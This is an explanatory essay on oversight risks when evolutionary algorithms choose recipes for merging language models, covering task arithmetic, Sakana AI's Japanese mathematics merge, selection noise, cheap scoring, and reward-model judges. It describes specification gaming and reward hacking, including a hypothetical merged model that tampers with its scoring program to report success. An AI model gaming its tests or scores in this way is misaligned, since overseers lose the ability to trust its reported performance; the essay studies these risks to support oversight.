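# Oversight risks when evolutionary search chooses how AI models are combined

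## Model merging and the evolutionary search for recipes

Model merging combines the weights or layers of existing AI models to make a new one. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. The new model is called a merge, and the models it is made from are its parents. Merging usually requires no further training, so it takes little compute, and it has caught on with hobbyists as well as researchers. In *Mergenetic*, Minut, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) report that merges make up about 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

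Every merge follows a recipe that specifies which parent models to combine, in what proportions, and with which layers. People used to choose the recipe by hand. Since 2024 they have also been able to use an evolutionary algorithm, which tries hundreds or thousands of recipes and keeps those that score best on an automatic test. The choice then depends on a score that someone defined beforehand, and the oversight risks come from whatever that score doesn't measure.

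### Fine-tuned models, adapters and task vectors

Most parents are fine-tuned models. A developer takes a base model, which has already had long and expensive training on general text, and trains it further on a smaller set of examples, such as Japanese documents or worked mathematics problems. This changes the weights somewhat but not the architecture.

Storing a full copy of the weights for every speciality is wasteful, so many developers instead train an adapter, which is a small set of weight changes added to a base model whose own weights stay frozen. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a table of weights W in the base model, LoRA learns two thin tables, B and A, and the adapted model uses W + sBA, where s is a scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold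 about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The Hugging Face Hub, a public repository of models, hosts hundreds of thousands of these adapters, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026).

The arithmetic of merging goes back to Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, who defined the task vector: the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of its base model. For a LoRA adapter the task vector is simply sBA. Adding a task vector back to the base model reproduces the fine-tuned model, and adding several at once gives a merge:

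merged weights = base weights + λ₁ × (task vector 1) + λ₂ × (task vector 2) + …

Each λ is a mixing weight, a single number that sets how much one parent contributes. Here is the sum for an invented model with three weights and two parents, with λ = 0.5 for parent A and λ = 1 for parent B.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Parent A | 1.4 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
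| Parent B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Task vector A | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Task vector B | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Merge | 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

For the first weight, 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.1) = 1.1. The other two columns work the same way.

Mixing numbers like this often yields a working model, though it is not obvious that it should. When Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors from image classifiers, the merged models kept on average 98.9% of the separate classifiers' accuracy. They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss of fluency. So a task vector can carry a disposition as well as a skill, and adding that vector to a model adds both.

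The usual explanation for why merging works is that the parent models share a base. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives a bound for the simplest merge, an equal average of two parents' weights. The merged model's loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) exceeds the average of the parents' losses by at most (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parents' weights and L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Parents fine-tuned from one base have weights that are close together, so the bound is small. Models trained separately from scratch have weights that are far apart, and their internal units come in unrelated orders, so averaging them combines unrelated features.

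Even closely related models interfere with each other when merged. In the table, parent A lowers the third weight and parent B raises it, so the two changes partly cancel in a plain sum. Two remedies, TIES and DARE, recur in the experiments below. TIES discards the smallest changes, picks the dominant direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. In the table, it would drop A's −0.2. DARE sets a random share of each task vector to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. Both methods add settings to the recipe, most importantly the share of each task vector to keep.

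### Mixing weights and rearranging layers

All of this happens in the parameter space, a term used in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024). The merged model keeps its parents' architecture, and only the weights change. Akiba, Shing and colleagues also merge models in the data flow space, where every layer keeps its original weights and the recipe sets the path that text takes through the layers. The text might pass through most of one model and then alternate between layers of both. Hobbyists had already been stacking layers this way, mostly by copying one another's recipes, and called it "frankenmerging".

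With two models of 32 layers each and a route of 60 steps, there are 65⁶⁰ possible routes, a number with 109 digits. Akiba and colleagues cut this down by laying out three copies of the 64 layers in order and searching only over which of the 192 slots to switch on. They also let the search scale the signal wherever it jumps between layers, because a layer works poorly on input unlike what it received in training. Removing the scaling from a finished merge reduced its performance by more than 20 percent.

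### One evolutionary run, step by step

Choosing a recipe by hand meant trial and error. In *Evolutionary Model Merging with MergeKit* (2024), Charles Goddard, who wrote the merging toolkit mergekit, describes the routine as trying dozens of merges, evaluating each one manually, and building a mental picture of how the settings relate to the result.

This is hard partly because the settings depend on one another. In *Evolutionary Negative Module Pruning for Better LoRA Merging*, Cao, Gou and colleagues (2026) merged six adapters and then removed one layer of one adapter at a time. Some removals improved the merge, but removing every layer that had looked harmful on its own made it worse, since a layer that hurts in one combination can help in another. Searching over combinations of layers to remove worked better, raising average accuracy relative to the specialists from 90.0% to 96.4% with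 TIES as the merging method.

An evolutionary run automates the trial and error. It begins with a batch of recipes, each a short list of numbers. The software builds the merged model, or candidate, that each recipe describes. It tests each candidate on a fixed set of questions, and a fitness function scores the answers. The algorithm keeps the recipes with the best scores and varies them to produce a new batch. This cycle, called a generation, repeats until the budget runs out, and the best-scoring candidate is the result.

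Algorithms differ mainly in how they vary the recipes. The usual choice for merging is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It treats each recipe as a point in a space with one dimension for every number in the recipe, and draws each new batch at random from a cloud in that space. After scoring, it moves the centre of the cloud towards the best candidates and stretches the cloud along the directions in which good candidates tended to lie. For example, if recipes do well when one mixing weight rises and another falls, later batches will contain more recipes of that kind. It also widens or narrows the cloud as the search proceeds. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so it does not take into account why a candidate scored well or what else it does.

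### The Japanese mathematics model

Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI in Tokyo set out to make a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They published the work in March 2024, and a revised version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. They picked the three parent models themselves, one Japanese model (Shisa Gamma) and two English mathematics models (WizardMath and Abel). All three were fine-tuned from Mistral 7B.

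The final test was MGSM-JA, a set of 250 school-level word problems in Japanese, translated from the first 250 questions in the test portion of GSM8K, an English collection. For the search, the team translated the remaining 1,069 test questions, so no question was used in both the search and the final test. They had first tried GSM8K's much larger training portion but dropped it because the developers of open mathematics models had already trained on it, which made scores on it unreliable.

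An answer counted as correct only if the last number in the output was right and the reasoning was in Japanese, which a language-detection program checked.

The recipe for the parameter-space merge had only six numbers, a mixing weight for each of the three parents and the share of each parent's task vector to keep. The team's rule for batch size gives nine candidates per generation for six numbers, so the run of 1,000 candidates lasted about 111 generations. This fits the report by Sakana AI (2024) that the final model was the best performer on the search questions over 100 to 150 generations and was then tested once on MGSM-JA. The candidates produced about a million answers during the search, far more than anyone could read.

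The table shows the percentage correct on MGSM-JA and the average across nine general Japanese tasks that the search never used for scoring.

| Model | MGSM-JA | Japanese suite |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese parent) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (mathematics parent) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (mathematics parent) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| TIES merge, settings from a tutorial | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE with TIES, settings from a tutorial | 35.2 | 66.3 |
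| Best result from fine-tuning one parent on the search questions | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Evolved mixing weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Evolved layer route | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both combined | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The gain over the parent models is large, and it persisted on questions not used in the search. The two layer-route figures are probably slightly too high, because the team tried every ordering of the models and reported the best scores.

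How much better the search was than a skilled person is less clear. Sakana AI reports that its researchers first tried to merge Japanese and mathematics models by hand and failed to find good recipes. They knew the field, but Sakana AI does not say how many recipes they tried. The tutorial settings in the table are a weak substitute for an expert's patient tuning. The search did at least find a recipe that was not obvious. Its mixing weights added up to nearly 2, so it amplified the parents' changes where a person might have averaged them.

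The score also combined mathematical ability with the ability to understand and answer in Japanese. WizardMath solves 83.2% of the GSM8K test in English, so its 18.4 on MGSM-JA is a poor measure of its mathematics. Using a larger pair of models, Akiba and colleagues looked at problems that a merge solved and its mathematics parent did not. In some cases the parent had misunderstood the Japanese question or reasoned wrongly, and in others it had reasoned correctly but written the answer in English. Part of the rise in score therefore came from a change in the language of the output, which the team wanted and had written into the fitness function.

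Some abilities outside the fitness function improved and others declined. The merge with evolved mixing weights averaged 4.4 points higher than its Japanese parent on the Japanese suite, which the team calls surprising, but about half of the rise came from one of the nine tasks, a version of the same mathematics test. On JNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the score fell from 72.1 to 65.7 in this merge and to 50.3 in the combined merge. The team noticed the decline because it ran the suite afterwards, but it did not examine safety behaviour. The team notes that the work does not cover alignment, that the merges inherit their parents' limitations, and that some responses lacked logical coherence.

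People still chose the parent models, and their choice mattered somewhat. In a slightly modified version of the search, accuracy on MGSM-JA fell from 50.0 to 40.8 when the team added as many as eight irrelevant models to the pool, including a biomedical model and several for other languages.

### How the method has spread

Mergekit was already the standard tool for merging models by hand, and *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) reports that it has been used to create thousands of merged models. Within weeks of Sakana AI's release, Goddard added an evolutionary mode. The user lists the parent models, chooses the tests and how much each one counts, and starts the run. By default, the search stops after about 100 merges and saves the best recipe.

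Minut and colleagues built the Mergenetic library on top of mergekit. It offers 19 evolutionary algorithms, where mergekit has only CMA-ES, and a graphical interface for people who do not write code. Its main advantage is faster scoring. On one consumer graphics card, Mergenetic scores 0.67 candidates an hour if each answers 1,000 questions, and about 17 an hour if each answers 20. When Minut and colleagues reran the Japanese mathematics case with similar parents and only 100 questions for the search, they still got 42% correct, against 24% for the best parent. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a related method, MERGE³, that reduces the computation needed for scoring roughly fiftyfold by testing on fewer questions and estimating ability from the answers. These savings make evolutionary merging practical for individuals. They also mean that the search keeps or discards each candidate on less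 evidence, which matters when a score contains errors.

Newer methods let the search set more of the recipe. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025), Abrantes, Lange and Tang of Sakana AI let the search decide where to divide the models for merging, which people used to choose, and use a measure of "attraction" to pick which models to pair. *Hyper-ES* (2026) searches over a separate drop rate and mixing weight for every adapter in every group of weights, so the recipe grows from a few numbers to a long list that is hard to read.

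*EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes how the search proposes recipes. The system records every recipe it has tried along with its score, and labels the top 30% winners and the rest losers. It then trains a small neural network to turn losing recipes into something closer to winning ones, and uses that network to propose the next batch. At the end of a round, the best merges replace the original parents and the search starts again. With ten parents, 200 scoring questions per benchmark and a separate merge for each benchmark, EvoGM had the highest test accuracy on five of eight benchmarks. A single merge for all eight averaged 0.380, ahead of the other merging methods but behind the 0.405 that the paper lists for the best single parent.

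The replacement of parents matters most for oversight, because after one round the parents are themselves merges that no person selected. Tracing a behaviour to its source then requires the lineage, the record of which parents and recipes led to the final model.

### What choosing by hand included

Goddard's tutorial gives a small example of a requirement that can be missed when a search replaces a person. Merged models often fail to follow any one prompt format, the fixed layout that marks where a request ends and a chat model's reply begins. Goddard writes that someone merging by hand can get the right behaviour fairly easily by adjusting weights across layers. Because an algorithm was now making the adjustments, he had to write an extra scored task that rewards a model for stopping when its answer is complete. Nobody had needed to specify this before, because a person trying out a merged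 model notices at once if its replies don't end.

He could add the task because he knew about the problem. An overseer worries more about faults that nobody thought to list. Jiang and colleagues warn that a merged model may inherit biases, privacy problems or unsafe behaviour from its parents, and they recommend carefully choosing the parents and testing the result, but EvoGM's own search selects on benchmark accuracy.

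A good score does not show that the parent models contributed useful knowledge. Liu and colleagues took 958 public adapters for one Llama model and merged selections of them for 62 tasks, tuning the mixing weights on a small set of examples from each task. An adapter trained directly on those examples averaged 65.7% accuracy. Merging it with 30 public adapters raised the average to 67.5%, but the merge still reached 67.2% when the team replaced the contents of those 30 with random numbers, so most of the gain did not depend on what the public adapters had learned. The team did find that knowledge transferred when they merged adapters made for closely related tasks. They tuned the weights by gradient descent rather than evolution, but the same caution applies to scores from evolutionary search.

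Many people who merged models by hand were chasing leaderboard positions, and Akiba and colleagues call the craft a "black art" that runs on intuition. Goddard's case shows one check that a person made in passing and a search did not. We can only infer how many others there were and how often they caught something serious. Still, people who merged by hand handled every merge they tried, even when they tried dozens, whereas a person running a search may handle only the winner. The question for everything that follows is which of the things people checked when choosing a recipe, knowingly or not, are missing from a score.

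## Fitness scores and how selection rewards the wrong merge

A fitness function is a proxy for what its designer wants. Specification gaming occurs when a candidate scores well on that proxy but fails to do what the designer wanted. This doesn't require a scheming model. A merge has no knowledge of the search that produced it, and the search keeps whatever scores best.

A candidate's score on the test questions can differ from the average it would get on unlimited similar questions marked the same way, and both can differ from its value to the person who ordered the search. A winning score can mislead in four ways.

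A merge's score differs by chance from the score it would average over many sets of questions. If two equally capable merges answer the same 200 questions and one gets a few more right because those questions happen to suit it, the search keeps that one.

When a fitness score doesn't match the aim, it rewards the wrong thing even when averaged over many evaluations. For example, the fitness function for the Japanese mathematics model would give full marks to a merge that reasoned badly in fluent Japanese but reached the right number.

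A merged model can get worse at tasks the fitness score doesn't cover, even when the score accurately measures what it is meant to measure. The merge with evolved mixing weights got better at Japanese mathematics, but its score on the inference test JNLI fell.

A candidate interferes with the test when its output changes the scoring itself. In a hypothetical case, a merged model tested on programming tasks could write code that makes the scoring program stop early and report success.

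Chance error isn't specification gaming in the strict sense, because the merge scored well only by luck, and a fresh set of questions will usually show this. Fresh questions marked the same way don't help with a gap, hidden damage or interference.

### How far luck can carry a winner

Suppose every candidate in a search has a true accuracy of 70% and answers 200 questions, the number Jiang and colleagues used per benchmark in EvoGM. Each answer is right with probability 0.7, so its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The average over 200 answers has a variance of 0.21/200, so each candidate's score has a standard deviation of √(0.21/200) ≈ 0.032, or about 3.2 percentage points.

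If the search scores 1,000 such candidates, all equally good, the winner will score around 80%, about 10 points above its true level. This is because the largest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

Real candidates differ in true accuracy. If that accuracy varies around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, adding its variance to that of the noise gives measured scores a variance of 3.24² + 2² = 14.5 and a standard deviation of 3.8. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is then about 3.24 standard deviations, or 12.3 points. True quality accounts for 4/14.5 of the variance, about 28%, and on average for the same share of the winner's lead. The true lead is therefore about 3.4 points, and the remaining 9 points come from luck.

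A search with 200 questions also picks a weaker merge than it could. The best of the 1,000 candidates is really about 6.5 points above average, but the chosen merge has roughly half that advantage. Using more questions reduces both problems.

| Questions per candidate | Standard deviation of one score | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 16.2 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 12.3 | 3.4 |
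| 1,000 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 5.2 |

The 2-point spread is an assumption, and it may be too large for some pools of parents. Hitit et al. (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, found that most of the more elaborate merging methods typically brought no notable improvement over the base model. They did not measure the spread within a search, but their result suggests that many recipes for an arbitrary set of parents perform about equally well. If the true spread is 1 point, the winner's measured lead barely changes, at about 11 points, but its true lead drops to about 1. A large lead on the scoring questions is therefore almost no evidence of a large improvement.

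All of this assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, but in a merge search they are not, because the candidates usually answer the same questions. If the question set is easy, all scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. Only the error specific to each candidate can mislead the search. If three quarters of the error variance is shared, the candidate-specific error has a standard deviation of 1.6 points instead of 3.2, and the best of 1,000 equally good candidates scores about 5 points too high.

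Recipes with few free numbers shrink the effect further. The recipe for the Japanese mathematics model had six, and late in a run many of the candidates are so similar that they give nearly the same answers. If 1,000 candidates behave like 30 distinct ones, the expected maximum falls from 3.24 to about 2.04 standard deviations. Six numbers also leave little room to fit the quirks of a particular question set, much less than the far longer recipes that Hyper-ES searches over.

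When the questions stay fixed for the whole run, a recipe that scores well by luck keeps that advantage, and similar recipes bred from it will tend to share it. Drawing new questions each generation stops this luck from being inherited, but makes comparisons between generations noisier.

Testing the winner on unused questions, as Akiba and colleagues did, gives an unbiased estimate of its score but doesn't change which merge won, whereas retesting a shortlist can. Testing the top 20 candidates on 1,000 new questions each takes 20,000 answers, a tenth of what the 200-question search has already used. Akiba and colleagues needed this less because they tested each candidate on 1,069 questions. Since then, there has been pressure to use fewer questions per candidate.

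### Scoring with a fiftieth of the questions

*MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt to score merges on a small set of questions, and it cuts the computation needed for scoring roughly fiftyfold. The researchers choose the questions at random, having found that more elaborate methods did no better, and then estimate how each merge would have done on the remaining questions.

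The prediction uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations such as the SAT. Each question i has a difficulty βᵢ and a list αᵢ of the abilities it calls for, and each model has a list of abilities γ. The chance of a right answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·γ + βᵢ)),

which rises as the model's abilities match what the question needs and falls with difficulty. The team estimates the question values from public leaderboard results, and each parent's abilities from its answers to the full question set, a cost it pays once. It then assumes that a merge's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents' abilities. For each new candidate, only those few weights remain to be estimated from the small set. The basic estimate of a candidate's accuracy is

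τ × (share correct among the questions asked) + (1 − τ) × (average predicted chance on the rest),

where τ is the fraction of questions asked. With 20 questions out of 1,000, the observed answers get 2% of the weight directly and the prediction gets 98%. A refined version gives the observed answers more.

On six merged models, these estimates came closer to full-set accuracy than plain random sampling or earlier estimators of the same kind, even with about 1.5% of the questions. This is good evidence that the method predicts the accuracy of ordinary merges, but weaker evidence about a search, which selects the candidate with the highest estimate and so tends to select one whose estimate is too high. Mencattini and colleagues first prove a guarantee that assumes the error stays below some bound for every recipe. They acknowledge that this assumption may be too strong in practice, and turn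 to a bound on the expected error. But a small expected error for each recipe does not by itself keep the winner's error small. In the 200-question example, a typical score is off by 2.6 points, while the highest score among 1,000 equally accurate candidates is off by about 10.

The weighted-sum assumption also fails where it would be most useful. As the team acknowledges, merging sometimes degrades a model because the parents' weights interfere, and then its abilities are not a simple mixture of theirs. The team responds that it cares only about merges that improve on their parents, but the search must also score the damaged ones to reject them.

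The final accuracies on the Japanese mathematics test show what the saving costs.

| Search | Candidates | Questions each | Time on one consumer graphics card | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akiba and colleagues' model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 62 days | 49% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 100 | 21 hours | 42% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 50 | 12 hours 20 minutes | 38% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 30 | 10 hours 30 minutes | 38% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 20 | 10 hours 15 minutes | 34% |

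Chance error would produce a fall like the one from 42% to 34%, though differences this small between single rows could themselves be noise. The gap to the first row mixes two causes, since that search also tried nearly six times as many candidates. Even the run that used the least compute beat the best parent, which scored 24% in Minut and colleagues' version of the experiment. Selection based on little evidence can therefore still improve on the parents, but it loses a good part of the gain, and the scores it produces during the search are a poor guide to what the merge can do.

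### A measure that counts any right answer

Adding test questions doesn't help when the fitness score rewards something other than the intended skill. For example, a merge can score higher by learning to format its answers as the scoring program expects, without getting better at mathematics. Mencattini and colleagues checked for this by merging their Italian model with itself. They reasoned that if the search were only fitting the prompt template, the self-merge should improve too, but its score fell. The check is useful but limited, because merging a model with itself can only rescale or thin out changes it already has. Some of the gain in the real merge could still have come from the mathematics parent's answer formatting.

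The gap is easier to measure in AC/DC, a Sakana AI system that evolves a group of merges alongside the tasks that test them. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, judge the group by a measure called Coverage. For Q questions and N models,

Coverage = (1/Q) × (number of questions that at least one of the N models answers correctly).

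The system also chooses its final group of three or eight models to maximise Coverage on the tasks it generated itself.

Without correction, this measure would reward guessing. On a question with four options, a random guesser is wrong with probability 0.75. Eight independent guessers are all wrong with probability 0.75⁸, about 0.10, so they would reach about 90% Coverage. To correct for this, Dai and colleagues removed the answer options from four benchmarks, used a language model to discard questions that make no sense without them, and had another model judge the free-form answers. They also capped those answers at 256 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), partly to discourage guessing through long reasoning.

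This deals with blind guessing from a list, but Coverage still rewards variety in answers as well as knowledge. If eight models each have a 20% chance of answering correctly, and their attempts are independent, the group covers 83% of such questions. A user who asks the group a question gets eight answers and has to know which one to trust.

The paper offers two ways to see how much this matters. One is a control in which the general-purpose parent model answers each question three or eight times with some randomness. The other is Best-of-N, in which a judge model or reward model picks one answer from the group's attempts. The table shows the group's lead in percentage points, averaged across the same four model families.

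| Compared with | Coverage, 3 models | Coverage, 8 models | Best-of-N, 3 models | Best-of-N, 8 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parent, sampled as often | +2.4 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +2.0 |
| Larger model, asked once | +2.7 | +10.2 | −2.9 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o, asked once | −4.5 | +3.0 | −10.8 | −7.2 |

Eight small merges beat a much larger model by 10 points on Coverage. But eight samples from one small parent beat it by 8 points, so most of that lead comes from having eight attempts against one. When a selection method has to choose a single answer, the lead over the larger model nearly disappears and the lead over GPT-4o becomes a deficit. The comparison is imperfect because the Best-of-N tests use the ordinary multiple-choice versions of four benchmarks.

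Only the lead of about 2 points over the resampled parent remains, on both measures. Nearly all of it comes from the DeepSeek family. Across the three Qwen families, the eight-model group's lead averages 0.4 points on Coverage and zero on Best-of-N. On a fifth family, Llama 3, the merges did worse than the resampled parent, which Dai and colleagues attribute to parents that merge badly.

A tougher comparison splits the eight attempts among the three original parents, with three each for the general and coding models and two for the mathematics model. The parents' average Coverage was 0.4 to 2.7 points higher than the evolved group's in all three Qwen families and 6.7 points lower in DeepSeek. Dai and colleagues fairly object that the split is arbitrary and set by hand, and that the evolved group did better on the free-form versions of the knowledge benchmarks in three families. Still, a team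 that looked only at Coverage against a single large model would credit the evolutionary search with a gain that came mostly from making more attempts.

In the same system, a technical setting can act as an unstated preference. During evolution, AC/DC stops every answer at 512 tokens, so a model that would have reached the right answer at token 600 may get no credit. Dai and colleagues describe this as selection pressure for concise answers. They give the example of a physics question that an evolved model finished within the final test's limit, while most of the other models ran past it.

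They also retested the models on mathematics and code with a shorter limit. The evolved groups' Coverage lead over the larger models widened in all four families, by 4 points on average with three models and nearly 6 with eight. Their lead over the resampled parent grew by 2 to 6 points in two Qwen families, hardly changed in the other, and shrank by 5 to 6 points in DeepSeek. So the limit probably selected for brevity in some runs, but part of the advantage over the larger models seems to come from those models' wordier answers. Dai and colleagues regard the effect as useful, and it often would be, but a developer who wanted models to show their full working would have got ones that show less of it, because of a length limit set in a configuration file.

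### Damage that an average hides

In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) found that merged models' text could degenerate locally, becoming repetitive or incoherent, even when overall performance appeared to improve. They merged language models to bring them closer to human preferences, using sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and three methods: plain task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE with TIES. Some recipes mixed models, and others extrapolated, pushing a model further in a direction that training had already moved it.

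The study shows that degenerate merges can be among the high scorers, which a search favors. It doesn't show how often a search would end up with one, because no evolutionary search chose these recipes. If a benchmark extracts only the last number from an answer, a garbled paragraph before it won't affect the score, though a person reading a handful of replies would probably notice it. Dai and colleagues evidently met a cruder version of the problem, since AC/DC includes a filter that discards merges whose output is gibberish.

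A merge may also damage a whole skill. *Souper-Model* (2025) compares TIES and DARE with simple averaging of carefully chosen models. It reports that TIES and DARE preserved certain abilities but severely weakened others, such as tool use, the ability to call outside software correctly. A search scored on mathematics would not penalize those recipes for the loss of tool use.

Unmeasured traits don't always get worse as the score improves, though. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) looks at calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When the mixing weight on one Gemma model's task vector rose from 1.1 to 2.0, accuracy on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 62.8% to 31.7% and the calibration error rose from 0.34 to 0.61, so a search on accuracy alone would have avoided the badly calibrated merges. Some recipes that mixed the models in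 more moderate proportions improved both accuracy and calibration. The risk depends on whether the unmeasured trait and the score improve together among the top-scoring candidates, and nobody can know that without measuring both.

### Evolving adapters against a judge

So far the scores have mostly come from questions with known answers. Qualities such as helpfulness have no answer key, so developers use a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to grade responses. Because a reward model only approximates human judgement, it creates more opportunities for specification gaming, usually called reward hacking in this setting.

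*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses reward models to guide an evolutionary search. The search starts with 32 LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B, all with small random weights, and evolves them for 50 generations. It makes each new adapter by adding random noise to a parent, and 30% of the time it also blends the two weight tables, A and B, of one adapter with those of another. Each adapter gets three scores. A public reward model grades helpfulness and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, grades harmlessness, using 256 prompts that change every generation. Honesty is accuracy on 100 fixed questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The selection algorithm, NSGA-II, favours an adapter if no rival scores at least as high on all three and higher on at least one. Among those adapters, it prefers the ones that differ most from the rest.

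Guo and colleagues compared the result with ORPO, a standard method that trains on preference data by gradient descent, using medians over 30 runs of each.

| Test | ORPO | EvoPref | EvoPref's safest adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | 75.0% | 75.5% | 74.8% |
| MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 | 7.58 | 7.62 | 7.53 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.5% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| Safe responses to 500 hostile prompts | 89.7% | 91.2% | 93.8% |

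The improvement is largest where the final test most resembles the fitness function. The same Llama Guard model that graded harmlessness during the search also decided which responses were safe in the final test, and the 100 TruthfulQA questions used for selection are among the 817 in the final test. On MT-Bench, which is graded by GPT-4, a model not used in the search, the gain is 0.04 points and the safest adapter does slightly worse than ORPO. Both gaming the fitness function and real improvement in the selected qualities would produce this pattern, so the experiment can't show which occurred.

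On HarmBench, a separate collection of hostile prompts, the safest adapter gave 91.2% safe responses against 86.4% for ORPO. This is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that the gain doesn't depend on one set of attacks. Only a different judge, or people, could show that it doesn't depend on Llama Guard's blind spots. Guo and colleagues say that their reward models and Llama Guard capture true alignment imperfectly, and that human evaluation was beyond the study's scope. They read 100 sampled responses and found more variety than in the gradient-trained models, but they did not test for reward hacking, so the lack of any report of it is only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

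Guo and colleagues' main claim concerns diversity, where their results are stronger. EvoPref exceeded 60% accuracy in 82.5% of 50 prompt groups, compared with 70.0% for ORPO. A run ends with about 187 adapters on average, and roughly a third of them trade some safety for helpfulness. Guo and colleagues warn that such a search could also find harmful adapters. They say practitioners need to inspect the stored adapters before deploying any, but inspecting nearly 200 per run is a lot of work.

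### Evidence that evolution can resist gaming

However, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that a form of evolutionary search is less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a model against a reward. Their method makes 30 variants of one model by adding random noise to all its weights. It scores the variants, moves the original weights toward those that did well, and repeats the process from the new weights.

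To see how each method behaves under a poor measure, the team trained Qwen-2.5-7B to give short answers using a reward that was easy to game. The reward depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color", the reference was "Red", and any other three characters would have earned as much. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols when the team applied no penalty, or only a small one, for drifting away from the original model. A larger penalty stopped this. The evolutionary method had no such penalty and never produced nonsense, although its rewards were about as high. At its best setting, it earned an average reward of 0.919, against 0.911 for the best GRPO setting, and drifted about half as far from the original model.

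The test is fair in that the gap between measure and aim was wide and the evolutionary method did not exploit it. It is also small, with one model, one task and four runs per setting. Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning explores by varying each token, so it has many chances to find a symbol that earns a high reward. The evolutionary method rewards a region of weights instead of a single point, and an isolated trick usually stops working when the weights shift slightly. The researchers say direct evidence for this explanation is still lacking.

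If the second reason is right, it applies only partly to merging. CMA-ES also moves a cloud of candidates, and the centre of the cloud reflects many scores. But merging usually keeps only the single best-scoring candidate, which discards that protection at the last step and also maximises chance error. Using the merge at the centre of the final cloud might reduce both risks. This is an inference from how the algorithms work, and a direct comparison could settle it.

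Weight averaging can also protect the judge. WARM (weight-averaged reward models) merges several reward models that share a starting point but differ in their training settings. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) averages six, following the inventors' advice. The hope is that the models' individual errors will partly cancel, leaving fewer for the training process to exploit.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) offers some support for this. During ordinary reinforcement learning on a small Gemma model, the reward kept rising while the model won fewer and fewer comparisons against its starting version, a classic sign of reward hacking. WARM lessened the decline, but a method that reshapes the reward itself did better.

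Averaging reward models can't remove an error they all share. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a test in which every reward model preferred biased responses. Under reinforcement learning, the bias grew with all three protective methods tested, and it grew much faster with WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, than with the other two. When a reward model instead just picked the best of several responses, the winner was biased more often as the number of responses increased. This procedure is closer to what a merge search does with its candidates.

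## Unexpected solutions in evolutionary search

Evolutionary searches produced high scores for the wrong reasons long before anyone merged language models. Researchers who evolved programs, robot controllers and simulated creatures mostly treated these episodes as bugs, fixed them, and told colleagues about them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) records some of them. The organisers put out a call on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, with the contributors as co-authors.

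The anecdotes fall into four classes. In one, the fitness function measured something other than what the researcher wanted. In another, candidates benefited from a bug in software or hardware. For example, in 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Candidates earned perfect scores by producing a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. The other two classes are mostly welcome surprises, and they cover solutions that exceeded what the researchers had thought possible and solutions that resemble ones in nature. The four cases below all involve a badly specified fitness function.

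### Creatures that scored for jumping without jumping

Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures, built from connected blocks, to jump as high as possible. His first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. It generally produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but it occasionally produced motionless towers whose centre of gravity was high from the start.

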